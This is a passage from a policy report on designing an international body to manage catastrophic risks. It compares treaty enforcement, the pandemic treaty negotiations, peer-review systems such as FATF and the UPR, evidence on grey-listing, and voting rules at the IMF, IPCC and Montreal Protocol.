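| Reputation | Trust in later negotiations | It matters less to a state that others cannot avoid dealing with |
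| Exclusion from the body | A vote and a say in its rules | It costs little if the body decides little |
| Trade measures | Sales to members, through tariffs or bans | Members pay too, and outsiders may retaliate |

Barrett finds that payments between states have almost no effect by themselves on what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve, because nobody can enforce the payments either. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett argues that these payments replaced the problem of cutting rich countries' emissions with the problem of getting those countries to pay.

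One solution is to collect money from members in advance. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that members pay into a common fund and receive refunds according to how much they cut emissions. A member that reduces its efforts then loses money it has already paid in. The difficulty is persuading governments to make a large initial deposit.

Members can also threaten to reduce their own efforts if a state leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how this threat both rewards states for staying and punishes them for leaving, but carrying it out also harms the members who do so. Any threat to withhold vaccines during an epidemic has the same problem.

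The Council could encourage participation by reserving its detailed technical findings, joint exercises and help with preparations for states that accept the same scrutiny as other members. Its warnings, though its most useful product, would be a poor incentive because non-members can read them once they are published, and withholding them from non-members would endanger everyone, including members.

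Trade measures have the best record, mainly because of the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) between members and non-members. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more of the market. The treaty also needed a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, which Barrett and Dannenberg interpret as a way of getting membership past the tipping point. They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

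The trade ban does not deserve all the credit. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages:

- Scientists agreed on the cause and the remedy.
- Reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed.
- People easily understood the danger of skin cancer.
- Most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and some influential states had reason to act alone.

In the worked example, those influential states would have had a cost below 3. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) emphasises equity, flexibility and accountability, and aims to apply the protocol's lessons to drug-resistant infections. Few of the Council's risks have all these advantages.

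Retaliation is another difficulty. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. In his calculations this can bring every country in, but he assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg do not find such a promise believable. If outsiders can retaliate, at best each state wants to join only if enough others do, so all of them may stay out.

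In a laboratory experiment, groups of players voted on whether to tie cooperation on trade to a shared good. In one version, a single vote was enough to impose the link, while the other required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Players tried the link more often when one vote was enough, but they coordinated more successfully under the majority rule and did better overall. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but the result favours agreeing on trade measures before anyone imposes them.

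The Montreal ban was also easy to justify because it covered the same chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate. A general tariff on a country that refused to admit reviewers would be much harder to defend. The Council's treaty could let members restrict trade with a state in goods directly connected with a risk, such as dangerous pathogen samples, if that state will not show that it handles them safely.

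### The test in health

Governments accepted binding duties on outbreaks long before they began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. After the SARS outbreak, which some countries failed to report, states revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. *The Ebola Outbreak* (Mackey, 2016) says the revision required them to report potential international outbreaks and to maintain minimum capacities for surveillance, laboratory work and emergency response.

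Many of the old problems returned when Ebola struck West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. WHO was partly to blame. A panel set up by its board concluded that WHO lacked the "capacity or organizational culture" to respond and had put "good diplomacy" ahead of necessary action. A legal duty to report is of limited use if the body that receives the reports hesitates to act.

Poor countries may also break the rules because they cannot afford laboratories and trained staff, and penalties would not help them. A commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine wanted the World Bank and the IMF to help pay for the required capacities. Another group of experts proposed an Accountability Commission, created by the UN Security Council, to assess responses to outbreaks independently. The Council would need to help states that are unable to comply and publicly criticize those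 that refuse. The need to tell these states apart is a good reason to send reviewers rather than rely on questionnaires.

The amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 met far less political resistance than the Pandemic Agreement. *Addressing the interdependencies* (Zhao, Calmy and Kazatchkine, 2026) attributes this to the amendments' focus on technical updates to procedures that states had followed for decades. Governments accepted stronger versions of existing duties more readily than a new deal on vaccines and technology.

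The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot operate without an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. That bargain is the main obstacle to the agreement. Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and hoped to finish by May 2026. They missed that date and now aim to have it ready for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

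Developing countries fear that they will supply the pathogens and then be unable to get the vaccines. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round called for contracts with manufacturers, according to Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). African states want pathogen materials and data to stay in the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would have to accept the supplier's terms for access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Indonesia's negotiator said no country wants its response to a pandemic to "depend on charity", as quoted in Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

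The delegates also disagree about more technical matters. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and which body a new advisory group would report to. Delegations told the Third World Network, which published the article, that their positions were converging.

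In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, argues that the negotiators are wrong to use pathogen access as leverage, because manufacturers can often get the same material elsewhere and restrictions would slow scientific work. He would instead enforce benefit-sharing when a company seeks permission to sell its product, which a government can refuse. Pakistan's negotiator replied that finding a sequence elsewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

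Love's criticism fits Barrett's model, in which a benefit keeps members from leaving only if they can withhold it from outsiders. Governments can withhold permission to sell much more reliably than they can withhold a virus. But governments with large markets have the most leverage, and many of them already have good access to vaccines. Poorer countries would depend on those governments to use their leverage.

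In January 2026 the United States left WHO, a move that Zhao and colleagues see as part of a shift towards selective bilateral agreements. The withdrawal is a serious setback for anyone designing a universal body. WHO lost one of its largest funders, while the United States can still read WHO's public alerts, buy vaccines and negotiate directly for samples. What the United States lost by leaving was not enough to keep it in, though this does not prove that membership was not worthwhile, since governments also leave organisations for domestic political reasons.

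Zhao and colleagues conclude that shared surveillance systems can no longer rely on universal participation. The Council should likewise be able to work without one or two major powers, using public data and studying the absent powers' effects on other countries. It would also need to offer major powers something they cannot easily buy or arrange for themselves. The best candidate may be a credible review of their rivals, since American officials valued the IMF's financial assessments partly because other important countries had to undergo them.

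### The sovereignty objection

Governments have serious reasons to resist outside examination. They answer to their own citizens, while an international reviewer does not. A critical report can influence elections, investors and negotiations even if its advice is not binding. Disclosure can also reveal military secrets or weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The scope of reviews may also grow after states have joined, as it did in 2012 when the IMF's board extended country reviews to all significant spillovers without amending the treaty.

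The usual reply is that states already accept procedural duties like these. Nearly every government consults with the IMF, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention admit international inspectors. These governments still make their own policies, but they must explain some of them and let others check certain facts. The relatively easy passage of the health amendments also suggests that governments treat procedural duties differently from demands to share money or technology.

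Procedural duties should also need smaller inducements than the duty to act. Suppose each state that discloses data and receives reviewers loses 4 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. By the same calculation as before, a members-only benefit of 3 would keep everyone in, compared with 7 for the duty to act. These numbers are illustrative, and a government with something to hide may lose more by disclosing than by acting.

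States may refuse to take part in a procedure even when they are free to ignore its advice. China stopped its IMF consultations when it expected an unwelcome verdict on its currency, and Argentina went ten years without a consultation. The United States left WHO even though WHO could not compel it to follow health advice. States accept procedures more readily when they expect the results to be tolerable.

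The Council's treaty can address part of the objection by limiting members' duties. Members would not have to follow the Council's advice, could keep specified military information secret, and would take on new duties only with their consent. The treaty should also require a state to give a year's notice before leaving and to keep reporting during that year. A determined government could still leave, but not as soon as reviewers found something embarrassing.

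### Does existing law already bind states on AI?

If international law already obliged governments to control catastrophic risks, the Council's founders could present its procedures as a way of carrying out an existing duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is.

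Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that also covers AI. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no excuse for delaying cost-effective action to prevent environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. Treaties and courts have since applied similar reasoning to public health, chemicals and biotechnology.

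Druzin and colleagues also draw on the right to life. Human rights bodies have held that states must protect people from foreseeable threats as well as refrain from killing them. The threat need not be immediate, since the UN Human Rights Committee has considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm abroad that originates in its territory. Druzin and colleagues argue that these rulings together oblige a state to assess the dangers of AI and to license and supervise its development.

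The first step is open to challenge. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that the legal status of the precautionary principle was still under debate and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described only a "trend" in that direction. In 2024 it told states that they "must apply the precautionary approach", but that opinion concerned greenhouse gases and the sea. Some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment. Others think it allows governments to act under uncertainty but does not require them to.

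The right to life provides firmer support, but many of the rulings concern identifiable local hazards, such as a waste site or a reservoir near homes. The European Court of Human Rights has also used a stricter test in policing cases, where authorities are at fault only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A court would have to extend the law considerably to cover a disputed danger to all humanity.

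Human rights law also does not directly bind the private companies that develop most advanced AI, although a state can be at fault for failing to regulate them. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty containing the right to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right also binds states as customary law, which applies without a treaty. That is plausible for the basic ban on arbitrary killing, but harder to establish for a detailed duty to license AI.

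Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would establish only some of the four duties.

| Duty | What the existing-law argument could establish |
|---|---|
| Join the Council | Nothing. A general duty to cooperate does not oblige a state to join a particular body. |
| Disclose | Perhaps a duty to share information about a specific danger. In 2001 the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and Britain to do so over a British nuclear fuel plant. |
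| Admit reviewers | Nothing specific. |
| Act | A duty to assess and regulate risks at home, with considerable freedom over the method. |

Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so their article is not a ready-made basis for the Council. Citizens could still use the argument in court against a government that did nothing. The principle could also help to defend trade restrictions. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But in an earlier case about hormones in beef, it held that precaution does not override the wording of trade agreements. If the Council wants its members to be able to restrict dangerous goods, its treaty should spell out when they may do so.

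## Setting up peer review

A treaty can require governments to admit reviewers without specifying who the reviewers will be. The IMF sends its own economists to conduct Article IV consultations, whereas peer reviewers come from other governments that will later be reviewed themselves.

Peer reviewers are officials from other states, so they know from their own jobs how a ministry can comply on paper and do nothing, and a government cannot easily dismiss them as outsiders who have never run anything. But they also have allies to protect, and they may go easy on a country that will soon be reviewing theirs. Peers need an agreed standard more than IMF staff do, because without one a review is only one government's opinion of another. They also need a separate procedure for follow-up, because peer reviews of the same country are often five or more years apart, while an IMF team normally returns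 within a year.

### Five working systems

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, are the most demanding of the five systems compared here. The UN Human Rights Council has run the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) of all UN members since 2008. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on civil nuclear power stations, review one another's reports at regular meetings. WHO organises Joint External Evaluations of countries' readiness for epidemics, and the FSB reviews how its members regulate finance.

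| System | Obligation | Publicity | Consequence of a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF mutual evaluations | A condition of belonging to FATF or one of its regional bodies | Full report and ratings | Closer monitoring, then a place on a public list |
| Universal Periodic Review | Expected of every UN member, every four to five years | Documents and a webcast session | The state accepts or merely "notes" each recommendation |
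| Convention on Nuclear Safety | A treaty duty to report and attend, normally every three years | Many national reports are public, but debates are confidential | Questions from other parties |
| Joint External Evaluations | Voluntary, although states must report on themselves every year | Reports are usually public | Often a national action plan, with no penalty |
| FSB peer reviews | A political commitment by members | Published reports | Peer pressure and later progress checks |

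States can skip even a universal review. Israel missed its human rights review in January 2013, though it took part that October, and the United States stayed away from its own in November 2025.

In *Transversal G20 response to Covid-19* (2020), Luckhurst, Ertl and colleagues proposed a voluntary, advisory G20 peer review of pandemic preparedness, which states would join out of self-interest. They point out that many countries fail to comply with the health regulations even though these are binding, which is a good reason not to rely on legal duties alone. But a voluntary review lets governments that expect to do badly stay out, and those are the governments the Council would most need to examine.

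### Before the visit

A review usually begins with the government's account of itself. In the UPR, each state writes a national report largely in its own way, while FATF uses a detailed questionnaire. An open-ended report takes less work and lets a government explain its circumstances. A questionnaire exposes gaps and makes countries comparable, although officials may learn to answer the questions without fixing the problems. FATF (2024) puts the burden of proof on the country, which must show that it has the required laws and that they work. The country submits its answers about its laws seven months before the assessors' visit and its evidence of results about four months before.

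The Council would need a source besides the government's own account, because few governments volunteer their worst failings. FATF asks other members how well the country has cooperated with them, and lets the country respond. The UPR adds two documents to the national report, one drawn from UN bodies and the other from campaign groups and other outsiders.

Reviewers can be chosen by lot or by skill. The UPR draws three states by lot to oversee each review, which makes it hard for a government to pick friendly reviewers but takes no account of expertise. FATF assembles five or six trained experts, including at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. The Council would need to select by skill for subjects such as laboratory safety, but this gives influence to whoever does the selecting. FATF guards against this with a second group, usually of three people from countries other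 than the assessors' own, who check the plan and the second draft. This group cannot change the text, but the assessors must answer its substantive comments, and the country under review sees them.

Experts are scarce, so every FATF member must supply a minimum number of them. A member that falls short by June 2031, when the current round ends, will pay a charge that reflects the value of the missing staff.

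The Council's size would make this harder. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each of its three annual plenary meetings. At six to nine reports a year, it can cover its roughly 40 members every four to seven years. A Council with 190 members would need 21 to 32 years at the same pace. To review everyone within six years, it would have to complete about 32 reviews a year. With eight or nine experts on each review, that would mean filling 256 to 288 expert places annually.

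FATF manages the workload by leaving the reviews of most countries to nine regional bodies that use the same standards. The Council could do the same, or it could keep full reviews for the states whose failures would do the most harm abroad and give the others shorter ones.

### The visit and the draft

Reviewers in the UPR and under the nuclear convention work from documents and a meeting, without visiting the country, which is a large part of how the UPR reviews 193 countries in under five years. Documents are enough to establish that a law exists, but reviewers generally have to visit and ask people to find out whether it is enforced. A FATF visit takes 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them spent in meetings. The team can meet banks and other private bodies without officials in the room if it thinks their presence would inhibit discussion, and the host country must take precautions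 against listening devices.

The next choice is whether reviewers write a single verdict. In the UPR, individual states make their own recommendations, and a country now commonly receives more than 200. Criticisms stay in the list because no delegation has to agree with any other, but nobody ranks the recommendations or removes the contradictions. FATF assessors write one report of up to 100 pages, plus a technical annex, and pick out "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for each outcome that needs work. This is much more useful to a minister deciding what to do first.

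A country can exercise its right of reply by commenting on the draft or in a separate published statement. FATF uses comments, and allows at least 29 weeks for them between the visit and the plenary. The country has four weeks to respond to the first draft, then comments on the second and meets the assessors in person. The assessors must explain how they used the information it supplied, and tell it if they are unwilling to change their view. Several rounds of comments catch errors, but also give a persistent government several chances to wear the reviewers down. A single published reply, like the director's statement in an IMF package, is quicker and leaves the report unchanged, but the report will be published with its mistakes.

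A combination would probably suit the Council best. It could allow one round of factual corrections, publish the government's reply, and disclose any rating that reviewers changed between the first draft and the final report.

### The plenary, publication and follow-up

The plenary's decision rule affects how much criticism stays in the report. If every state must agree to each passage, a single ally of the country under review can hold out for softer wording. At FATF, by contrast, the plenary needs a consensus to change what the assessors wrote, though it must still adopt the report as a whole. The discussion takes three to four hours and focuses on a few disputed points, usually about five.

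Publishing peer reviews improves accountability but can discourage candour. The nuclear convention keeps debates confidential so that regulators can admit mistakes to one another, but the public cannot tell whether anyone asked the hard questions. FATF publishes its reports, and a country that prevents timely publication may face a special review. This is stricter than the IMF's policy, which requires a member's consent to publish. The Council could publish every rating and recommendation while keeping the discussion and sensitive data private.

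The UPR leaves most follow-up until the next review, although states may volunteer a progress report halfway through. FATF adjusts its follow-up to the results of each country's review. It expects every country to deal with its key recommended actions within about three years. Countries with good ratings report on their own progress, while peers check the progress of those with weaker ratings.

A special group reviews the countries with the weakest results. A country is referred to it if, for example, at least 15 of its ratings on FATF's 40 recommendations are in the bottom two grades, or its results are poor on at least six of 11 intended outcomes. It then usually has a year to improve before it risks public listing, or two years if it is among the least developed countries. The group gives priority to FATF members, rich countries and those with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly,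 cash and bank deposits). Like the IMF's list for compulsory financial assessments, this order of priority concentrates effort on countries whose failures would most affect others.

### What grey-listing costs

FATF has two public lists. A country on the "grey list" has agreed to an action plan with deadlines, as FATF (2026) explained when it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February. The "blacklist" is for high-risk countries, and in October 2026 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limits on financial dealings, and to apply extra checks to Burma.

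Grey-listing does not itself restrict transactions. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that markets do the enforcing, because banks and investors treat a listing as information about risk and may withhold money. Regulators encourage banks to use the lists. When FATF updated them on 30 October 2026, a US Treasury agency told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

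The best-known estimate of the damage from grey-listing comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Kida and Paetzold studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been grey-listed. They used machine learning to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates, and found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%.

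The 7.6% figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so a shortfall of that size lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9% of a year's GDP. The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and the fall is 4.8% with only one quarter on either side. Only about 0.7% of the observations involve grey-listing, so a few unusual countries could have a large effect on the result.

A later paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates that bank and capital inflows fell by less, 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or roughly a sixth to a third of the earlier figure. The data cover 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and some series run to 2024. To separate the effect of the listing from that of what investors already knew, Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

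Their results have weaknesses too. In the simplest version, which controls only for fixed differences between countries and between quarters, the fall in bank inflows is not statistically significant. It becomes significant after they add other variables, including US interest rates. That is puzzling, because US rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the controls for each quarter should already account for them. The data also omit money that moved to informal channels or cryptocurrencies, so the total loss may be smaller than the fall in bank inflows.

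Other research is divided. Kida and Paetzold cite Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found 7 to 10% fewer payments into grey-listed countries, and Kudrle, who found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens. A newer test of four kinds of finance, from cross-border bank lending to World Bank aid, found no significant link with FATF listing. This may be because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed checks on individual clients. A fall of 1 to 3% of quarterly GDP is therefore a more sensible working figure than 7.6%, and there may be no fall in some countries.

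Countries regained only 40 to 70% of their lost inflows after leaving the list, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. If listing cost a country inflows worth 2% of quarterly GDP, it would regain only 0.8 to 1.4% by reforming. Countries therefore have the strongest incentive to reform before they are listed, when they can still avoid the whole loss, which is a good argument for a clear warning period.

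The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. A similar list run by the Council would probably put less pressure on the largest states. It would also lack FATF's main advantage, which is that banks already have to consider money-laundering risk when they deal with foreign clients. Few companies have a comparable reason to check whether a country is ready for a pandemic.

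### Do governments change their policies?

Governments work to get off the grey list. FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October 2025, after they completed their action plans (FATF, 2025), and Algeria and Namibia the following June (FATF, 2026). In October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, but warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). At least ten countries therefore left the list in about a year. Some of these governments might have reformed anyway, but FATF probably deserves part of the credit, because the action plans had deadlines and were checked by a visit before removal.

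The effect on crime is much less certain. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but ratings for actual results were far lower. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that evidence that listing affects capital flows does not show that listing reduces money laundering.

The most widely cited figures for the UPR come from UPR Info, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. For *Beyond Promises* (2014), it asked governments, national human rights institutions and campaign groups in 165 countries what had happened to recommendations about halfway between two reviews. It found that 48% had led to some action, including partial implementation. This is close to the 54% that IMF staff found for their own advice, but both figures are flawed because they include reforms that governments had already planned. Governments and their critics may also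 disagree about what counts as action.

States accept roughly three-quarters of Universal Periodic Review recommendations, but acceptance is weak evidence of influence because many recommendations require little. For example, a state can easily accept a recommendation to "continue efforts" and is almost certain to meet it.

### How peer review goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that states will go easy on each other. *The Relational Politics of Shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) found that states in the UPR were gentler with their strategic partners, and that governments were more likely to accept criticism from a partner. Partners are therefore inclined to soften the criticism that would have the most influence.

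Lenient reviewers can miss problems, as Japan's experience under the nuclear convention shows. The convention requires governments to separate nuclear regulation effectively from the promotion of nuclear power. Japan took part in the review meetings, yet until 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, its regulator remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Designers can check for leniency by comparing the ratings reviewers give their own countries' allies with those they give other countries with similar records.

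In early reviews at the Human Rights Council, friendly states filled the list of speakers and left critics without a turn. Since the second round began in 2012, the Council has let every state that wants to speak do so, which stopped the crowding out but left little time for each. If 120 states share the 140 minutes available, each has 70 seconds. FATF's outside reviewers and its consensus rule for amendments seem to be stronger safeguards, because they protect a detailed text from pressure by states friendly to the country under review.

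Political targeting is the opposite problem. FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, none of them a member. FATF has since introduced numerical criteria for special review, which have helped. Members can now be listed too, as South Africa was until October 2025.

The criteria do not remove politics entirely. Any delegation may still nominate a country on other grounds, and FATF's public statements require consensus, so a country with a determined ally may avoid being named. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia was not on the blacklist in October 2026. Different treatment of countries with similar ratings is a sign of targeting, but outsiders can check for it only if the ratings are public.

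Box-ticking happens when governments improve their scores without reducing the risk. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries and territories and found no meaningful link between standard preparedness scores and infection rates. This may be partly because the scores measured laboratories and plans better than they measured political decisions or public trust. To counter box-ticking, FATF began rating results separately from laws, which exposed the gap between them. Its new round of reviews gives results more weight, but it is too early to say whether this will narrow the gap. FATF adopted the round's first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, and progress reports normally follow about three years later.

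The last problem is review fatigue, which shows up as late submissions, junior delegations and answers copied from the previous round. FATF now concentrates its legal review on rules that have changed since the previous review, which should save work, although it still examines all 11 outcomes. Each of the FSB's thematic reviews examines one subject across the whole membership. The first, in 2010, covered bankers' pay. Such a review requires less from each government and makes it harder for any country to complain that it was singled out.

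Reusing existing reviews would also save effort. The IMF and the World Bank can use a recent FATF evaluation in their own financial assessments instead of repeating the work. The Council could do the same with health, nuclear and financial reviews, and send its own teams mainly to examine how a failure in one of these fields would affect the others.

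## Dividing decisions among states, technical bodies and scientists

After a peer review produces its report, someone has to decide how to respond. The Council's design has states, technical bodies and scientists take decisions together, but that is too vague for a treaty. The Council would take at least five kinds of decision, and the people best suited to one kind are often poorly suited to another.

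| Decision | Who should decide | Who should only advise |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a risk is growing | Scientists and the Council's technical staff | States, which may correct facts |
| Issuing a warning | The head of the Council's staff | Scientists and the states concerned |
| Setting a standard | States | Technical bodies, which write the draft, and those who would have to comply |
| Imposing a consequence on a member | All states except that member | Reviewers, who establish the facts |
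| Spending money | States | Staff, who estimate the costs |

Scientists should decide what the evidence shows, such as whether a virus passes between people, because voting cannot settle questions of fact. Governments should decide on standards, penalties and budgets, because these impose burdens and citizens can often remove a government that imposes them unwisely. Citizens have no such power over a scientific panel.

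These roles overlap somewhat. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats the question of who builds and checks a risk model as inseparable from technical questions about the model. Even finding a risk "serious" involves a judgement about how much harm matters. States could make that judgement in advance by agreeing thresholds, and scientists could then say when a risk had crossed one.

Decisions about warnings are the hardest to assign because warnings have to come quickly. At WHO, the director-general declares an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of experts and the country concerned. In July 2022 the committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. One identifiable person answered for the decision, and the public knew what the experts thought. The Council could copy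 this arrangement, but should give its head a single long term, since a head who wants reappointment has a reason not to annoy large states.

### The IMF: votes weighted by money

Each IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes raise its total to 4,459. That total is 0.09% of all votes, while the United States has 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*).

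Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. A few need 70% of total voting power, and the most important need 85%. The IMF lists new allocations of Special Drawing Rights and amendments to its treaty in this last group. The United States has more than 15% of the votes, so it can veto these decisions as well as expulsions of members.

A country's voting power can differ from its share of votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) measures power with the Banzhaf index. Across all possible coalitions, the index counts the cases in which one member's departure would turn a win into a loss, and gives each member's share of the total.

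| Country | Power under a 50% rule | Power under an 85% rule | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.91% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.91% | 6.14% |
| China | 5.49% | 2.91% | 6.08% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.91% | 5.31% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.59% | 2.22% |

Under the 85% rule, the United States scores no higher than Japan on the index, even though it has a veto, because nearly every coalition that reaches 85% does so narrowly and would fail if either country left. But the United States alone can defeat a proposal that all other members support, whereas Japan would need allies with almost 9% of the votes. The index also treats all coalitions as equally likely, which they are not.

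Under a 58% threshold, American voting power would be 16.94%, very close to the American share of votes, but decisions would be harder to reach. Petróczy calculates that only 26% of possible coalitions could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

The Fund's current attempt to raise its quotas shows that a member with a blocking share can hold up an increase even after voting for it. In December 2023 the Fund's governors approved a 50% increase for every member. Justice Canada's text of the Articles requires 85% of voting power for any change in quotas, so the United States, which has a blocking share, must have voted in favour. But the increase takes effect only after members with 85% of quotas also consent in writing, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

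By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, and without it the total could have reached only about 82.6%. The Executive Board extended the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November. A month before that date, the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, as Newsroom America reported in *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

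IMF members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies a larger say and expected the change to take effect in 2012, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, according to The Express Tribune (2015). A country with a veto can therefore delay a decision for years even when its government supports it. The Council's founders should avoid any rule that requires one particular legislature to act.

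One argument for weighted voting is that rich countries contribute more when their money brings them control (Blomberg and Broz 2007, summarised by Petróczy). The Council would not lend, so this argument applies only to its budget. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, has a suitable rule for budgets. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that together provide 60% of contributions.

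### The climate panel: scientists write and governments approve

Money has no formal weight at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose 195 member governments decide by consensus. Its scientists' assessments of published research go through several stages:

1. Governments agree an outline and nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose among the nominees.
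2. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
3. Experts and governments comment on a second draft.
4. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers.
5. Delegates and leading authors meet, usually for a week or more, and go through that summary line by line.

At the meeting, delegates propose changes to sentences on a screen. The authors say whether the full report supports the new wording, and can resist a change that contradicts it. Small groups discuss the most contentious passages. If delegates still disagree about the science, the panel's rules allow the document to record both views.

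Governments "accept" the full report as a whole, meaning they consider it comprehensive and balanced but have not negotiated each line. The authors then make any changes needed for the chapters to match the approved summary. Critics object that the summary should follow the report instead. The IPCC permits only changes for consistency and lists them so that readers can check them.

When a summary needs consensus, it is easier for a government to get a sentence removed than to keep it in. A government that wants it removed can hold out until time runs short, while one that wants it kept has to find wording that everybody accepts. The authors have some protection against false statements, but much less against omissions, because a summary has to leave out most of the report anyway.

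### The Montreal Protocol: experts report and states vote

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Governments do not negotiate the wording of these reports. One panel studies the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third the technology and cost of substitutes. Many experts on the third panel come from industry, which helps them judge whether a substitute works but also makes rules on conflicts of interest necessary.

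The members then decide whether to tighten the controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an "adjustment" with a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries present and voting (a double majority). The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally starting six months after formal notice.

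The original 1987 rule required agreement from two-thirds of the members, who together had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. This gave great influence to the heaviest users, which were mostly rich countries. Developing countries were being asked to join and accept controls of their own, and in 1990 the members agreed to replace the consumption test with majorities among both rich and developing countries.

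In practice, members have made adjustments by consensus. In 2007 they agreed to end most use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of substitute chemicals, ten years earlier than planned. The voting rule probably still mattered, because objectors who know that others can outvote them have more reason to settle.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already covered by the treaty. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Council could use the same distinction. States would have to consent to each new subject, but a double majority could tighten the technical standards for subjects they had already accepted. This would give the Council more power than the IMF has over domestic policy, so some states would refuse to join. A narrow first list of standards, for instance on the safe handling of dangerous pathogens, would make the commitment easier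 to accept.

### The Labour Organization: employers and workers vote too

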